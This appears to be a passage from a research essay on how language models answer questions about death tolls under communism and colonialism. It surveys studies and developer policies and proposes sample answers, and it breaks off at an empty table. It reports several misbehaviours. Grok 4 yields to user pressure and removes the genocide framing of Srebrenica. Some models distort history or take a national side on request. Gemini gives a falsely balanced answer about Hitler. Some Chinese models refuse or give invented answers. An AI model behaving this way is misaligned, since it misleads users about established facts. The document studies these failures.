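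No published study seems to have asked models directly how many people an ideology killed and then checked the answers. The closest is *Fascism or Communism which one is worth, killed more people?*, a web page by the AI company Opper, which had six models debate the badly worded question in the title and vote yes or no. The models argued mostly about grammar, so the vote means little, but all six accepted that estimates generally put communism's death toll higher. Sonar Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast called this the "historical consensus" and cited the totals from the *Black Book* and Rummel without mentioning that historians have strongly disputed both.

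Sonar Pro also gave a range of 10 to 148 million deaths for communism and about 25 million for fascism, then wrongly stated that even the minimum for communism was higher. None of the six models explained whether deaths in the Second World War should be attributed to fascism. A single debate in which the models read each other's answers can't show how often they make such mistakes.

### Wrong facts and softened facts

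The simplest test compares answers with the historical record. Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026), in *High-Risk Memories?*, put 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine to three chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The questions covered how many people had died, who had killed them and who was guilty. Even the best chatbot's answers in its best language fully matched the historians' account only about half the time. ChatGPT put the number of Jews killed at Babyn Yar in September 1941 at 30,000 to 60,000, although the established figure is about 33,000.

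Makhortykh and colleagues collected these answers in September 2023, so the error rates are for chatbots that developers have long since replaced. The more interesting finding is that the chatbots usually did better on general questions about the Holocaust than on questions about lesser-known massacres.

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent test, covering 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, the researchers wrote a factual account and a revisionist one, a distorted version that a government or movement has promoted. For example, a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals in 1957 and contaminated whole villages, but Soviet officials said nothing or called it a small industrial accident.

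The researchers turned each event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question, a textbook passage, a museum label and a social media post, and gave them to five medium-sized models. Three other models judged by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual account. The researchers repeated the test with requests for the revisionist version. The table shows the percentage of answers that failed to match the factual account.

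| Model | Neutral request | Request for the revisionist version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6 | 96.9 |

When requests were neutral, the models seldom failed by presenting the revisionist version as true. This happened in 0.8 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's failures, or roughly one in a thousand of its answers, and in 4.2 per cent of Mistral-7B's failures, or roughly one in 75 of its answers. More often, the models left out or softened the worst facts. Ortu and colleagues give the example of describing a state-organised famine as "agricultural difficulties". Grok-3-mini more often treated both versions as equally valid.

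The number of failures also varied by kind of text. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches had the most, and fact checks and textbook passages had some of the fewest. A post of 280 characters has little room for detail, so the format may explain some of these omissions.

The percentages are imprecise, partly because the three judging models gave different results. One found that GPT-4.1-mini failed on 8 per cent of neutral requests, and another found 28 per cent. The researchers compared the judges with five human raters on only 30 answers, and the majority verdicts of the two groups agreed 86 per cent of the time. No historians helped to write the two accounts of each event, and Ortu and colleagues acknowledge that their own views influenced which facts they treated as essential. The results for debate arguments are also hard to interpret, because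 the scoring counts an answer as false balance if the user asked for opposing viewpoints and the model supplied them without saying which was right.

### Writing a false account is not the same as believing it

The failure rates of between 81 and 97 per cent measure how often models distort history when asked to, while the first column measures how often they do so when the user leaves the choice open. GPT-4.1-mini failed on 11.5 per cent of neutral requests and 80.7 per cent of revisionist ones. In at least 69 per cent of cases, therefore, it gave the factual account when the request was neutral and followed the user's instructions to distort it when the request was revisionist.

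People and language models can both produce arguments and dialogue that don't reflect what they treat as true. If a debating club assigns a member the case for British rule in India, the speech is poor evidence of what the member thinks. Similarly, a novelist may need a model to write a Soviet official who denies the famine of 1933, and a correction inserted into the official's speech would spoil the scene. To learn what a model treats as true, researchers have to ask it plainly, in a separate conversation, without requesting a particular answer.

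A model that writes what a user requests can still do harm, because people who read a social media post don't see the request behind it. It can also harm the user. One of Ortu and colleagues' sample requests is for a post defending a country against "false accusations" about an event. That request could come from a propagandist or from someone who mistakenly believes the accusations are false. If the model writes the post, the mistaken user becomes more confident in the error. The test doesn't distinguish between these two users, so its results can't show how often a model misleads someone who wanted the truth.

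Users can also get a distorted account without asking for anything that sounds false. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) describes a conversation about Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys in July 1995. International courts have ruled that this was genocide. A user asked Grok 4 to remove the word "genocide" from the opening of a summary and to present the matter as "an open question". Grok 4 agreed, citing objectivity. It changed the title to "The Srebrenica Events of July 1995" and moved the legal findings to a later section, where it presented them as one perspective among others. This kind of pressure was the main trigger of failures in all the models tested.

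### A tilt in judging causes

Researchers need causal questions that divide people politically but have an answer to check against if they are to detect a political tilt in causal judgement. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from studies in leading economics and finance journals. Each question describes a setting, names a cause and an outcome, and asks whether the cause raised the outcome, lowered it, had no significant effect or had mixed effects. The correct answer is what the published study found.

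Lee and colleagues identified 1,056 findings, out of 10,490, on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. In a typical case, the market side expects a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while the intervention side expects employment not to fall. Four language models inferred what each side would expect, without access to the published result. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the classifications and accepted more than 93 per cent.

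In 878 of the contested cases, the published result matched what one side expected, the intervention side in 507 and the market side in 371. Lee and colleagues tested 20 models, and 17 were more accurate when the result matched the intervention side's expectation. The average gap was 8.5 percentage points for closed models, which developers offer only through their own services, and 14.2 points for open ones, which anyone can download. Three models were more accurate when the result matched the market side's expectation: Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.9 points, Claude Opus 4.6 by 3.3 points, and Gemini 3 Flash by less than half a point. The average gap across all models was about 20 points for healthcare but only 1 point for trade.

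Lee and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because the pro-market questions were harder. When they compared questions on the same theme and of similar difficulty, the average gap for all 20 models only fell from 10.5 to 9.5 points.

Some of the gap may come from guessing. About 58 per cent of the published results favoured intervention, and a model may have learned that proportion from the literature. Suppose it can recall 40 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest, choosing the pro-intervention answer 58 per cent of the time. It would be right on about 75 per cent of the pro-intervention findings and 65 per cent of the pro-market ones, a gap of more than 9 points without any political preference.

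Guessing of this kind would produce about as many mistakes in one direction as in the other, but the mistakes Lee and colleagues found were not evenly split. The share that leaned towards intervention was larger than the share that leaned towards the market, by 2.3 percentage points among closed models and 7.3 points among open models. This suggests a real tilt towards intervention, but one that is much smaller in closed models than the gap in accuracy implies.

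The tilt seems to begin early in training. Lee and colleagues compared two Qwen models before and after instruction tuning, the later stage in which a model learns to follow requests. Both had a gap of about 10 points before tuning. Afterwards the gap was 16 points in one and 20 in the other, although both had become more accurate overall.

The study by Lee and colleagues is the closest test of ideological bias in causal judgement. Many other tests ask models for their political opinions or compare how well a model serves each side using paired prompts, which are two requests that differ only in political direction. Neither method measures whether a model identifies causes correctly. Lee and colleagues could count mistakes in both directions because each question had a published answer.

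Questions about the harm done by communism or colonialism rarely have a verifiable answer, because nobody can observe how history would have gone without either. Testing a model only on the direction of an effect also leaves out most of what people dispute. People who argue about collectivisation mostly agree that it raised the number of deaths, but they disagree about how many it caused and whether Marx's ideas were behind it.

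Researchers could test models' answers about history more directly using historical studies that report the direction of an effect, such as Kung and Chen's, which found that Chinese provinces under lower-ranking leaders lost more people in the famine. Until then, a tilt in a model's answers about health policy is weak evidence about whether its answers overstate capitalism's role in hunger in India or understate communism's role in hunger in China.

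### The language of the question

Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, ran the first well-known test of whether a language model's death tolls vary with the language of the question. They asked GPT-3.5, the model behind early versions of ChatGPT, how many people were killed in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. They asked about each airstrike 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked. The average estimate was 34 per cent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33 per cent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with margins of error of 11 and 12 percentage points.

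GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny an attack or describe a different one when the question was in the attacker's language. Some Turkish answers reported 13 Turks dead in a cave, but they were killed by Kurdish militants, not in a Turkish airstrike. Counting such answers as zero deaths would widen the difference between the languages to more than 50 per cent.

A death toll given in the victims' language isn't necessarily more accurate than a lower one given in the attackers' language. Steinert and Kazenwadel compared GPT-3.5's answers about Israeli airstrikes with Arabic news reports from the following days, which agreed with an independent database of conflict deaths. GPT-3.5's figures were too high in both Hebrew and Arabic, and the Arabic figures, which were higher, were further from the truth. The model had probably confused small airstrikes with famous, deadlier ones, or their death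 tolls with running totals for a whole war.

GPT-3.5 is now an old model. Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated the test on its successor, GPT-4, and found the same pattern, but they used only ten airstrikes from each conflict. One would also expect such an effect to be strongest for airstrikes between peoples who speak different languages.

More recent models still give different accounts in different languages, at least on a milder subject. In June 2026, Guey, Zhang and colleagues asked eleven models, in 12 languages, who was responsible for 21 inventions and discoveries, such as the radio and the aeroplane, for which people from different countries have competing claims (*Same question, different history*, 2026). They analysed 75,896 answers. The models mentioned the Russian physicist Alexander Popov in 85 per cent of answers about radio in Russian, but in 48 per cent of those in other languages.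 They mentioned the Wright brothers in nearly every answer about the aeroplane, whatever the language.

Asking in the language associated with an inventor raised the odds that the answer would name that person by about 80 per cent, enough to take a name from half of all answers to about 64 per cent. Only 4.6 per cent of answers presented one inventor as undisputed and left out every rival. When users simply asked who had invented something, 11.2 per cent of answers named only one person, compared with 3.1 per cent when the question named two candidates.

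These differences are mostly in which facts a model selects, since Popov did work on radio. Answers about death tolls could differ in the same way. A model could mention the Bengal famine when answering in Bengali and omit it in English without stating anything false in either language. Guey and colleagues didn't test this, and nine of their twelve languages were European.

Part of the explanation is what people can publish in each language. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined a public collection of web text that developers use for training. About 1.6 per cent of its Chinese documents shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among those that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the topic.

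The researchers gave a small open model extra training on such text to see whether its answers would change. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, while the retrained model answered that it is not and referred to "people's democracy".

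Commercial models show the same difference between languages. According to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a news report on the research, GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more friendly to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues also found, across 37 countries, that models portrayed governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The cross-country result is only a correlation, but the training experiment makes a causal link plausible. A government that censors accounts of a famine may therefore influence the answers of foreign models it does not control.

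A small study of Romanian history suggests that the language of a question affects models' answers less where the evidence is strong. Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, put 14 statements to 13 models in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. The answers agreed almost perfectly across languages that Ion Antonescu's wartime government was responsible for crimes in the Holocaust. They differed on whether the communist dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to people's welfare were "irrefutable", and the answers in Russian usually departed from the majority view.

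The models were also sometimes inconsistent. When Cocu and colleagues asked the same yes-or-no question four times in one language, all four answers matched in only 75 to 81 per cent of cases. Some models answered yes and then gave the same statement a low score on a scale from 1 to 10. The instructions forbade the answer "it depends", so some of this inconsistency may come from forcing a definite answer to a question that doesn't have one.

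### National viewpoints and instructions to take sides

Models can also favour one country's view of an event even when the language stays the same. For *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues wrote neutral descriptions of 109 historical events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. They added a statement of each side's view and asked four models which view was correct, with the option to answer that both were wrong or both were equally correct.

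For events involving the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American view 81 per cent of the time. Asking it to be unbiased barely changed the figure, which rose to 83 per cent. GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, chose the American view over the Soviet one in 64 per cent of cases, so models don't always favour the country where they were built.

One side may have been right more often, so a model that prefers that side isn't necessarily biased. Salnikov and colleagues didn't determine which view the evidence supported in each case, so Llama 4 Maverick wasn't necessarily the fairest of the four models just because it often answered that both views were equally correct. The comparison between the United States and China is also based on only 14 events, with three answers to each.

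The test is more informative about how easily a model changes sides. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini that it was a Chinese patriot, it chose the Chinese view 95 per cent of the time. Like the revisionist requests, this shows that the model can play a role. A screenshot of a model's answer about the Korean War is therefore worthless as evidence unless the reader can see the instructions that came before it.

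Comparisons of Chinese and American models often change both the developer and the language, so they can't separate the effects of the two. For example, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) reports that Chinese models working in Chinese rated many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably than American models working in English did. The American models gave more favourable ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists.

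### Refusals in Chinese and Western models

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, separated the effect of a model's country of origin from that of the language of the question. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, most of them in both Chinese and English, and repeated each question 100 times. In Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, and the five American models between 0 and 2.8 per cent. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but country of origin made a much bigger difference than language.

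Chinese law requires AI companies to keep their models from producing content that threatens the socialist system or national unity. Pan and Xu point out that their comparison of Chinese and non-Chinese models can't prove that the law caused the refusals, but it is still the most likely explanation. The two groups behaved much more alike on less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply less capable. Of the four Chinese models, one released before the rules took effect had the lowest refusal rate.

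Some answers were worse than refusals, because users who are refused at least know they have to look elsewhere. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek, the most recent of the four Chinese models, gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models.

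*R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's R1 model, distinguishes two kinds of censored answer. The model only apologized when asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, where the army crushed a protest movement in 1989. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it stated the Chinese government's position and barely touched on the movement's history. A test that counted only refusals would score this second answer as a success.

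Refusals can also depend on which country a question is about. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models the same political requests, set in China, a foreign country or an invented one. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the aim was a peaceful rally in support of the government.

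Liu and colleagues tested requests for help with political activity, not questions about the past, but their method would also work well for questions about death tolls. A researcher could describe the same famine and evidence under a Chinese, an Indian and an invented government, and check whether a model estimates the deaths under one government but declines to under another.

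## Balance, false balance and a fair answer

In February 2024 the statistician Nate Silver asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, who had harmed society more, "Elon tweeting memes or Hitler", referring to Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Gemini replied that it was not possible to say. Brussels Signal's *Users keep attacking Google AI-tool, now over its text-only results* (2024) quotes a version of the answer that mentioned Hitler's responsibility for millions of deaths but still concluded that both men "have had significant negative impacts in different ways".

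This is a clear case of false balance, which means presenting two claims as equally supported when the evidence favours one. Gemini had the decisive fact but drew no conclusion from it. Hitler did more harm than Musk whether we count all deaths, only deliberate killings or deaths per year, even if we blame Musk for every consequence of every false post.

Other comparisons, such as the ranking of the Soviet Union and British India, do depend on the attribution rule. "It depends" is a fair answer there, as long as the model explains what it depends on.

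A model could therefore try several rules that people would accept for both sides. It should state the ranking if all the rules give the same one, and otherwise say which rule gives which result. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, made a similar distinction when it called Gemini's comparisons with Hitler obviously absurd and some of its other answers merely controversial. Some questions have clear answers even on a subject as controversial as communism. Under any sensible rule, Cambodia's communist government killed a far larger share of its people than Czechoslovakia's did.

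### What developers and governments ask for

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document it calls a constitution. It announced the current version in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). The philosophers Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude should by default give balanced information on political questions and avoid unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. It should also stay accurate on sensitive topics and try to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". They call deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice".

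Gemini's answer would fail this standard, because people agree on both the facts about Hitler and the moral judgment of him. The standard is harder to apply to the deaths under communism, because historians agree on only some points. They broadly agree on how many people the Soviet police shot in 1937 and 1938, but not on whether Marx's ideas led to the shootings. A model therefore has to apply the standard to each part of the question separately.

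OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. Under the 2025 versions, models should describe significant views fairly and give each one attention in proportion to the evidence for it. They should usually take no side on moral questions, except on clear wrongs such as genocide and slavery. Giving space in proportion to evidence protects well against false balance. It helps less when two people accept the same evidence but define "killed by communism" differently.

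In July 2025 President Trump signed an order requiring language models bought by American federal agencies to be "truth-seeking", which includes being historically accurate and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The models must also be ideologically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into contracts and to ask sellers for documentation and a way for users to report bad answers. The guidance does not set a minimum score for answers about history.

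The order could bring a model's answers into conflict with the government that issued it. A 2025 White House proclamation puts communism's victims at more than 100 million. If a federal employee asked about this figure, an answer that acknowledged uncertainty, as the order requires, would have to mention that historians dispute it. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude's confidence should follow the evidence even where official bodies take a different position.

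China's rules protect a particular account of the past. The law forbids slandering the country's "heroes and martyrs", and since 2021 offenders have faced up to three years in prison. Officials also campaign against "historical nihilism", their term for accounts that undermine the Communist Party's version of its history. The party set out that version in a 1981 resolution, which attributes the hardship of 1959–61 to the mistakes of the Great Leap Forward, natural disasters and the Soviet Union's cancellation of contracts, and gives no death toll.

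Chinese regulators want models to answer some questions about history. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies were to test their models on at least 500 questions that the models should refuse and at least 500 that they should answer. The second set had to include questions about history. A model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. A model can pass by giving the party's explanation when asked about the famine.

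### What the paired-prompt score measures

Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) in November, while the Trump administration was stepping up what Fortune (2025) described as its campaign against "woke AI". Researchers gave six models 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. One pair concerned Democratic and Republican health policy.

The scoring instructions appear in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the two answers and judged whether the first was better, the second was better, or they were similarly helpful. A pair passed if the grader gave "similarly helpful" a probability above one half, and a model's score was the percentage of pairs that passed.

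| Model | Even-handedness score (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 |
| Grok 4 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 89 |
| Llama 4 | 66 |

Anthropic regards the differences between the top four as very small. The Claude models ran with their usual standing instructions, including one to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such instructions. GPT-5, used as a second grader, agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 per cent of a sample of pairs. But most pairs pass, and Anthropic's figure for agreement beyond chance implies that the two graders would have agreed on about 82 per cent by chance alone.

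Later Claude models scored as high or higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 for Sonnet 4.6. According to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, Anthropic reported 99 per cent for its three Claude 5.5 models in October. The site found no statement of how many prompt pairs were used, what graded them or the margin of error, so it ran its own test with 36 pairs and graders from other companies. Sonnet 5.5 passed on 35 or 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34 or 35, depending on the grader. With so few pairs, the true rates could be as low as 82 per cent.

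Even a score of 100 per cent would not show that a model's answers were right. Suppose Ruth asks for the best case that communism was the deadliest system in history, and Peter asks for the best case that capitalism was. The model writes Ruth a vivid essay built on Rummel's estimate of 62 million deaths in the Soviet Union. It writes Peter an equally vivid one built on an estimate of 165 million deaths in British India, without mentioning the English baseline behind that figure. The essays are similarly helpful, so the pair passes, but both readers get a number they shouldn't trust. The grader considers accuracy when it compares explanations, but it still rates two equally inaccurate ones as even.

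Ruth also never sees Peter's essay. The score describes pairs of answers, but each user reads only one. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed on 95 per cent of pairs, but acknowledged opposing views in only 46 per cent of its answers. The lower figure is reasonable if people asked for one-sided essays, but the even-handedness score is a poor basis for trusting any single answer as a balanced account.

The test can also penalise a model for being right. If one request is for the research showing that Soviet police shot about 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938, and another is for the research showing that they shot seven million, honest answers would differ in strength and the pair would fail, because archives support the first number and nothing comparable supports the second. Anyone who adapts the test to history must therefore judge the evidence first, to choose pairs in which both sides have a reasonable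 case.

Graders also sometimes pass empty answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude Appendix* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and people disagreed, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed such pairs. The even-handedness score may not reveal when both answers are equally empty, which is why Anthropic measures refusals separately.

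### Declining to give a verdict

Askell and Carlsmith point out that many people send a model the same message, so its way of answering works more like a policy than like a single choice. The most cautious policy for questions about the harm done by ideologies is to give no verdict. The argument for it has three premises:

- Which ideology did more harm is partly a moral question, and nobody can observe history without the ideology.
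- A company whose model talks to millions of people should not push them towards one side of such a question.
- A model that gives no verdict pushes them towards neither side.

There is some evidence that models influence people's political views. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations about politics with several models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, even though nobody had told the models to persuade anyone.

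Declining to judge can also influence people's opinions. Someone who asks whether Hitler was worse than Musk and is told that it is impossible to say may conclude that the comparison is close. Stray adds that a model trained to have no effect on opinions would have to hide information or even lie, because good evidence sometimes changes people's minds. He thinks why people change their minds matters more than whether they do.

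The point about morals and unobservable history also applies to only part of the question. How many people the Soviet state executed is a factual question, not a moral one, and historians have largely settled it. A model that won't discuss the number because the subject is political withholds their findings.

A defender can retreat to a narrower policy in which the model, like many teachers, answers the factual parts and declines only to say which ideology was worse or who deserves the blame. Few people seem to ask for such verdicts anyway. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of 250,000 conversations, about 5.75 per cent of Claude conversations in the United States touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01 per cent asked whom or what to vote for. Questions about history may differ, but these figures suggest that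 people want information far more often than instructions.

The narrower policy is sensible if it exempts judgements that almost nobody disputes, such as the one about Hitler. It still doesn't cover how a model should answer "How many people did communism kill?", since that user wants a number.

### Reporting the range of scholarly views

A model could instead report what historians and demographers have concluded. This policy also rests on three premises:

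- Specialists are better placed to judge the evidence than an AI company is.
- Where specialists disagree, it is fairer to report the disagreement than to pick a winner.
- Readers can draw their own conclusions from the range.

The last premise is doubtful, because a range doesn't show why the estimates differ. Published death tolls for communism run from 10 million to 148 million, and most of that spread comes from different definitions. A reader could easily mistake it for uncertainty about a single count and settle on the middle, about 79 million. But the midpoint between a count of killings and a count that includes famine deaths is not an estimate of either.

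Reporting specialists' views also requires judging them. A few researchers put the toll of China's famine below 4 million, and Rummel put Soviet deaths at almost 62 million. Listing these figures beside the others without comment would be false balance, but leaving them out would mean taking a side. The best reply weights views by the evidence, the approach set out in OpenAI's Model Spec. A model can report that most estimates of the Chinese famine fall between 15 and 46 million, and that the lowest ones conflict with the government's own death rates.

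Stray proposes to ask the public as well. Researchers would show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their view among others. The best answer is the one with the highest approval rate that is the same on both sides, which he calls "maximum equal approval". Suppose 80 per cent of people who think like Ruth and 20 per cent of people who think like Peter approve of one answer about communism, while 55 per cent of each group approve of another. His method chooses the second. On bitterly disputed questions, the best answer might satisfy only 20 per cent of each side.

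This would catch loaded wording that a developer had overlooked. It is less reliable on facts. Stray expects people who value accuracy to reject an inaccurate answer, but they can do that only if they notice the errors. Few readers know that Courtois's own list adds up to 94 million. Stray would also include views partly because many people hold them. Where censors have kept the evidence about a famine from the public, many people may hold a view that the evidence doesn't support.

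### Answering under a stated rule

The remaining policy is to state which deaths the answer counts, give the result, and say how it changes under another rule. Its premises are:

- "How many people did communism kill?" has no single answer until someone states which deaths count.
- Once the rule is clear, evidence can narrow down the number.
- A reader who can see the rule can reject it and ask for another.

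Askell and Carlsmith's discussion of honesty supports this approach. They write that a model can explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot, because the context makes the framework clear and the user can still ask whether tarot works. Likewise, a model can report a total that includes famine deaths without endorsing the view that famine deaths are killings. But it has to state which deaths the total counts, because people who ask about communism don't share a framework as tarot readers do.

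One weakness is that the model still chooses which rule comes first, and readers may remember the first number. A developer can reduce this problem by setting one order in advance for every ideology, so that an answer about communism doesn't begin with famine if an answer about colonialism begins with massacres.

Another objection is that people can invent a rule to make any opponent look worst. For example, one rule counts all Covid-19 deaths against communism, and another counts insulin rationing against capitalism. A model doesn't need to offer such rules. If a user insists on one, the model can apply the same rule to the other side, and many users will then see how broad it is.

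The most serious objection is that a rule for which deaths to count does not show that the doctrine caused them. The model's answer therefore needs carefully chosen verbs and a sentence explaining that whether the doctrine caused the deaths is a separate question.

For death tolls, this policy is better than the other two because readers learn what the number means. It can also include parts of both. The model can give a range to show uncertainty about the evidence under a single rule, and it can still decline to say which ideology deserves more blame.

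### Two sample answers

A short answer to "How many people did communism kill?" could read:

> If you count executions, famine deaths, and deaths in camps and during deportations, the total is roughly 30 to 60 million for the Soviet Union and China's famine of 1958–61 alone. Other communist governments add millions more, including about 2 million deaths in Cambodia. If you count only deliberate killings by officials, the total is much lower, but there is no reliable count for China. Soviet files record about 800,000 executions between 1921 and 1953. The popular figure of 100 million also includes war deaths, and historians dispute it. Government policies caused many of these deaths, but historians disagree about how much to blame communist ideas rather than dictatorship, war or particular leaders.

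The answer states the rule first because the number means little without it. The range of 30 to 60 million combines about 14 million Soviet deaths with 15 to 46 million in the Chinese famine, so its width reflects uncertainty about one kind of total, not a mix of definitions. The answer names the places it covers because "communism killed 30 to 60 million" would present a partial sum as a worldwide total.

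The answer's verbs also match the evidence. Soviet officials executed people, and the answer says so. It does not call famine victims "murdered", because historians disagree about how many of those deaths anyone intended. It mentions the figure of 100 million because many users will have heard it and will wonder why the answer is different. It ends by saying that policies caused many of the deaths, because the evidence supports this and a vague ending about "complex factors" would hide it.

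"Did capitalism kill more?" needs a different opening:

> Nobody has a reliable worldwide death toll for capitalism, so I can't give a sound ranking of the two systems. For particular governments, the result depends on which deaths you count. The Soviet Union executed about 800,000 people between 1921 and 1953, far more than British forces are known to have killed in India between 1891 and 1920. If you add camp deaths, and deaths from hunger and disease above a recent normal rate, the total is about 50 million for India and 14 million for the Soviet Union. Influenza may account for 20 million of the Indian deaths, and the Soviet figure leaves out ordinary years. People also disagree about whether a colony under foreign rule counts as capitalist.

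This answer declines to rank the systems, as Gemini declined to rank Musk and Hitler, but it gives a reason that the user can check, which is that the research doesn't provide the total needed to rank them. It then makes the comparison that the evidence allows and shows that the order reverses.

The answer mentions influenza and the missing Soviet years because correcting for them would narrow the gap. Removing the influenza deaths would lower the Indian total, and counting the missing ordinary years would probably raise the Soviet one. Omitting these points would make the evidence against British rule look stronger than it is. Whether India was capitalist comes last because it concerns the label and doesn't change the number of deaths.

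Neither answer subtracts lives saved, which belong in a separate answer about whether people lived longer under either system.

### A leading version of the question

Many users ask questions that assert a view. One might ask, "Why do people still defend communism after it murdered 100 million people?" Another might ask why people still defend capitalism after it murdered 100 million Indians. People cite both figures, but "murdered" is the wrong word for most of the deaths in either case.

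In October 2025, OpenAI tested the effect of such wording with about 500 questions on 100 topics, phrasing each topic in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Its models stayed close to neutral when the wording was neutral or slightly slanted, but showed moderate bias when it was emotionally charged. *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (Axios, 2025) reported that OpenAI found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its earlier models.

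The user who asked about communism could get this reply:

> Historians dispute the figure of 100 million, which includes people who died in famines and wars. Soviet executions, camps and famine, together with China's famine of 1958–61, alone account for roughly 30 to 60 million deaths. People who still defend communism usually argue that these governments betrayed its ideas, or that they also brought schools and health care to the poor. Critics answer that parties that followed Lenin set up dictatorships almost everywhere they took power.

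The user who asked about capitalism could get this one:

The figure of 100 million is an estimate of excess deaths in India under British rule, mostly from hunger and disease. It uses a normal death rate lower than any that censuses recorded there at the time. Measured against India's own death rate in the 1880s, the total is about 50 million. Defenders of capitalism usually argue that colonial rule by force was not a free market, or that markets have since lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. Critics answer that private companies and investors profited from the empire.

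Both replies briefly correct the number, then answer the user's question. The death tolls, the rules behind them and the degree of confidence are the same as in the answers to the neutral questions. The selection of arguments differs because these users asked why people defend a system. Neither reply repeats the word "murdered" or scolds the user for it.

A sincere question, unlike a request for a debating speech, should get the same facts whichever side the user seems to be on. A developer can check this by asking the question neutrally and then as a user from each side, and comparing the numbers and causal verbs in each user's reply with those in the neutral answer. Comparing the two users' replies only with each other could miss a model that slants its answers equally toward both sides.

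The check should continue past the first reply, where Anthropic's test stops. If the user insists that the real figure is 100 million, the model can ask which deaths that includes. It should change its estimate if the user produces better evidence, but not if the user only repeats the claim more angrily.

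## Training and checking a model's confidence about historical causes

An answer can have the right numbers and the right causal verbs and still express far too much confidence. Weather forecasters can correct their overconfidence because they soon find out whether each forecast was right. But no later event would show whether a model should give the claim "communist doctrine caused China's famine" a probability of 70 or 99 per cent.

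Developers can train and test a model on historical claims that people can check, but there is little evidence so far that good calibration on those claims carries over to the ones they can't.

### What a probability means for different claims

Later evidence settles some claims. In 1985 a historian could have given a probability that Stalin's police shot more than half a million people in 1937 and 1938, and the Soviet archives have since shown that they did. The Chinese government may open more of its files, so a probability that those files record a famine toll above 30 million is an ordinary forecast.

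For other claims, the best available check is a published causal estimate. Kung and Chen found that Chinese provinces under lower-ranking leaders lost more people in the famine. A model without access to their article could be asked to estimate how likely a sound study is to find this. Lee and colleagues tested models against published results in economics in a similar way. Studies are a less reliable check than archives because later studies can contradict them, as happened with the estimate of how many Rwandans hate radio drew into the genocide.

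No archive or study will show whether Russia would have had a famine in 1932 without Marx, so researchers can collect only specialists' opinions. If a model answers "70 per cent", the figure could be its degree of belief or its estimate of how many specialists would agree. A survey can check only the estimate.

| Claim | What "70 per cent" means | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
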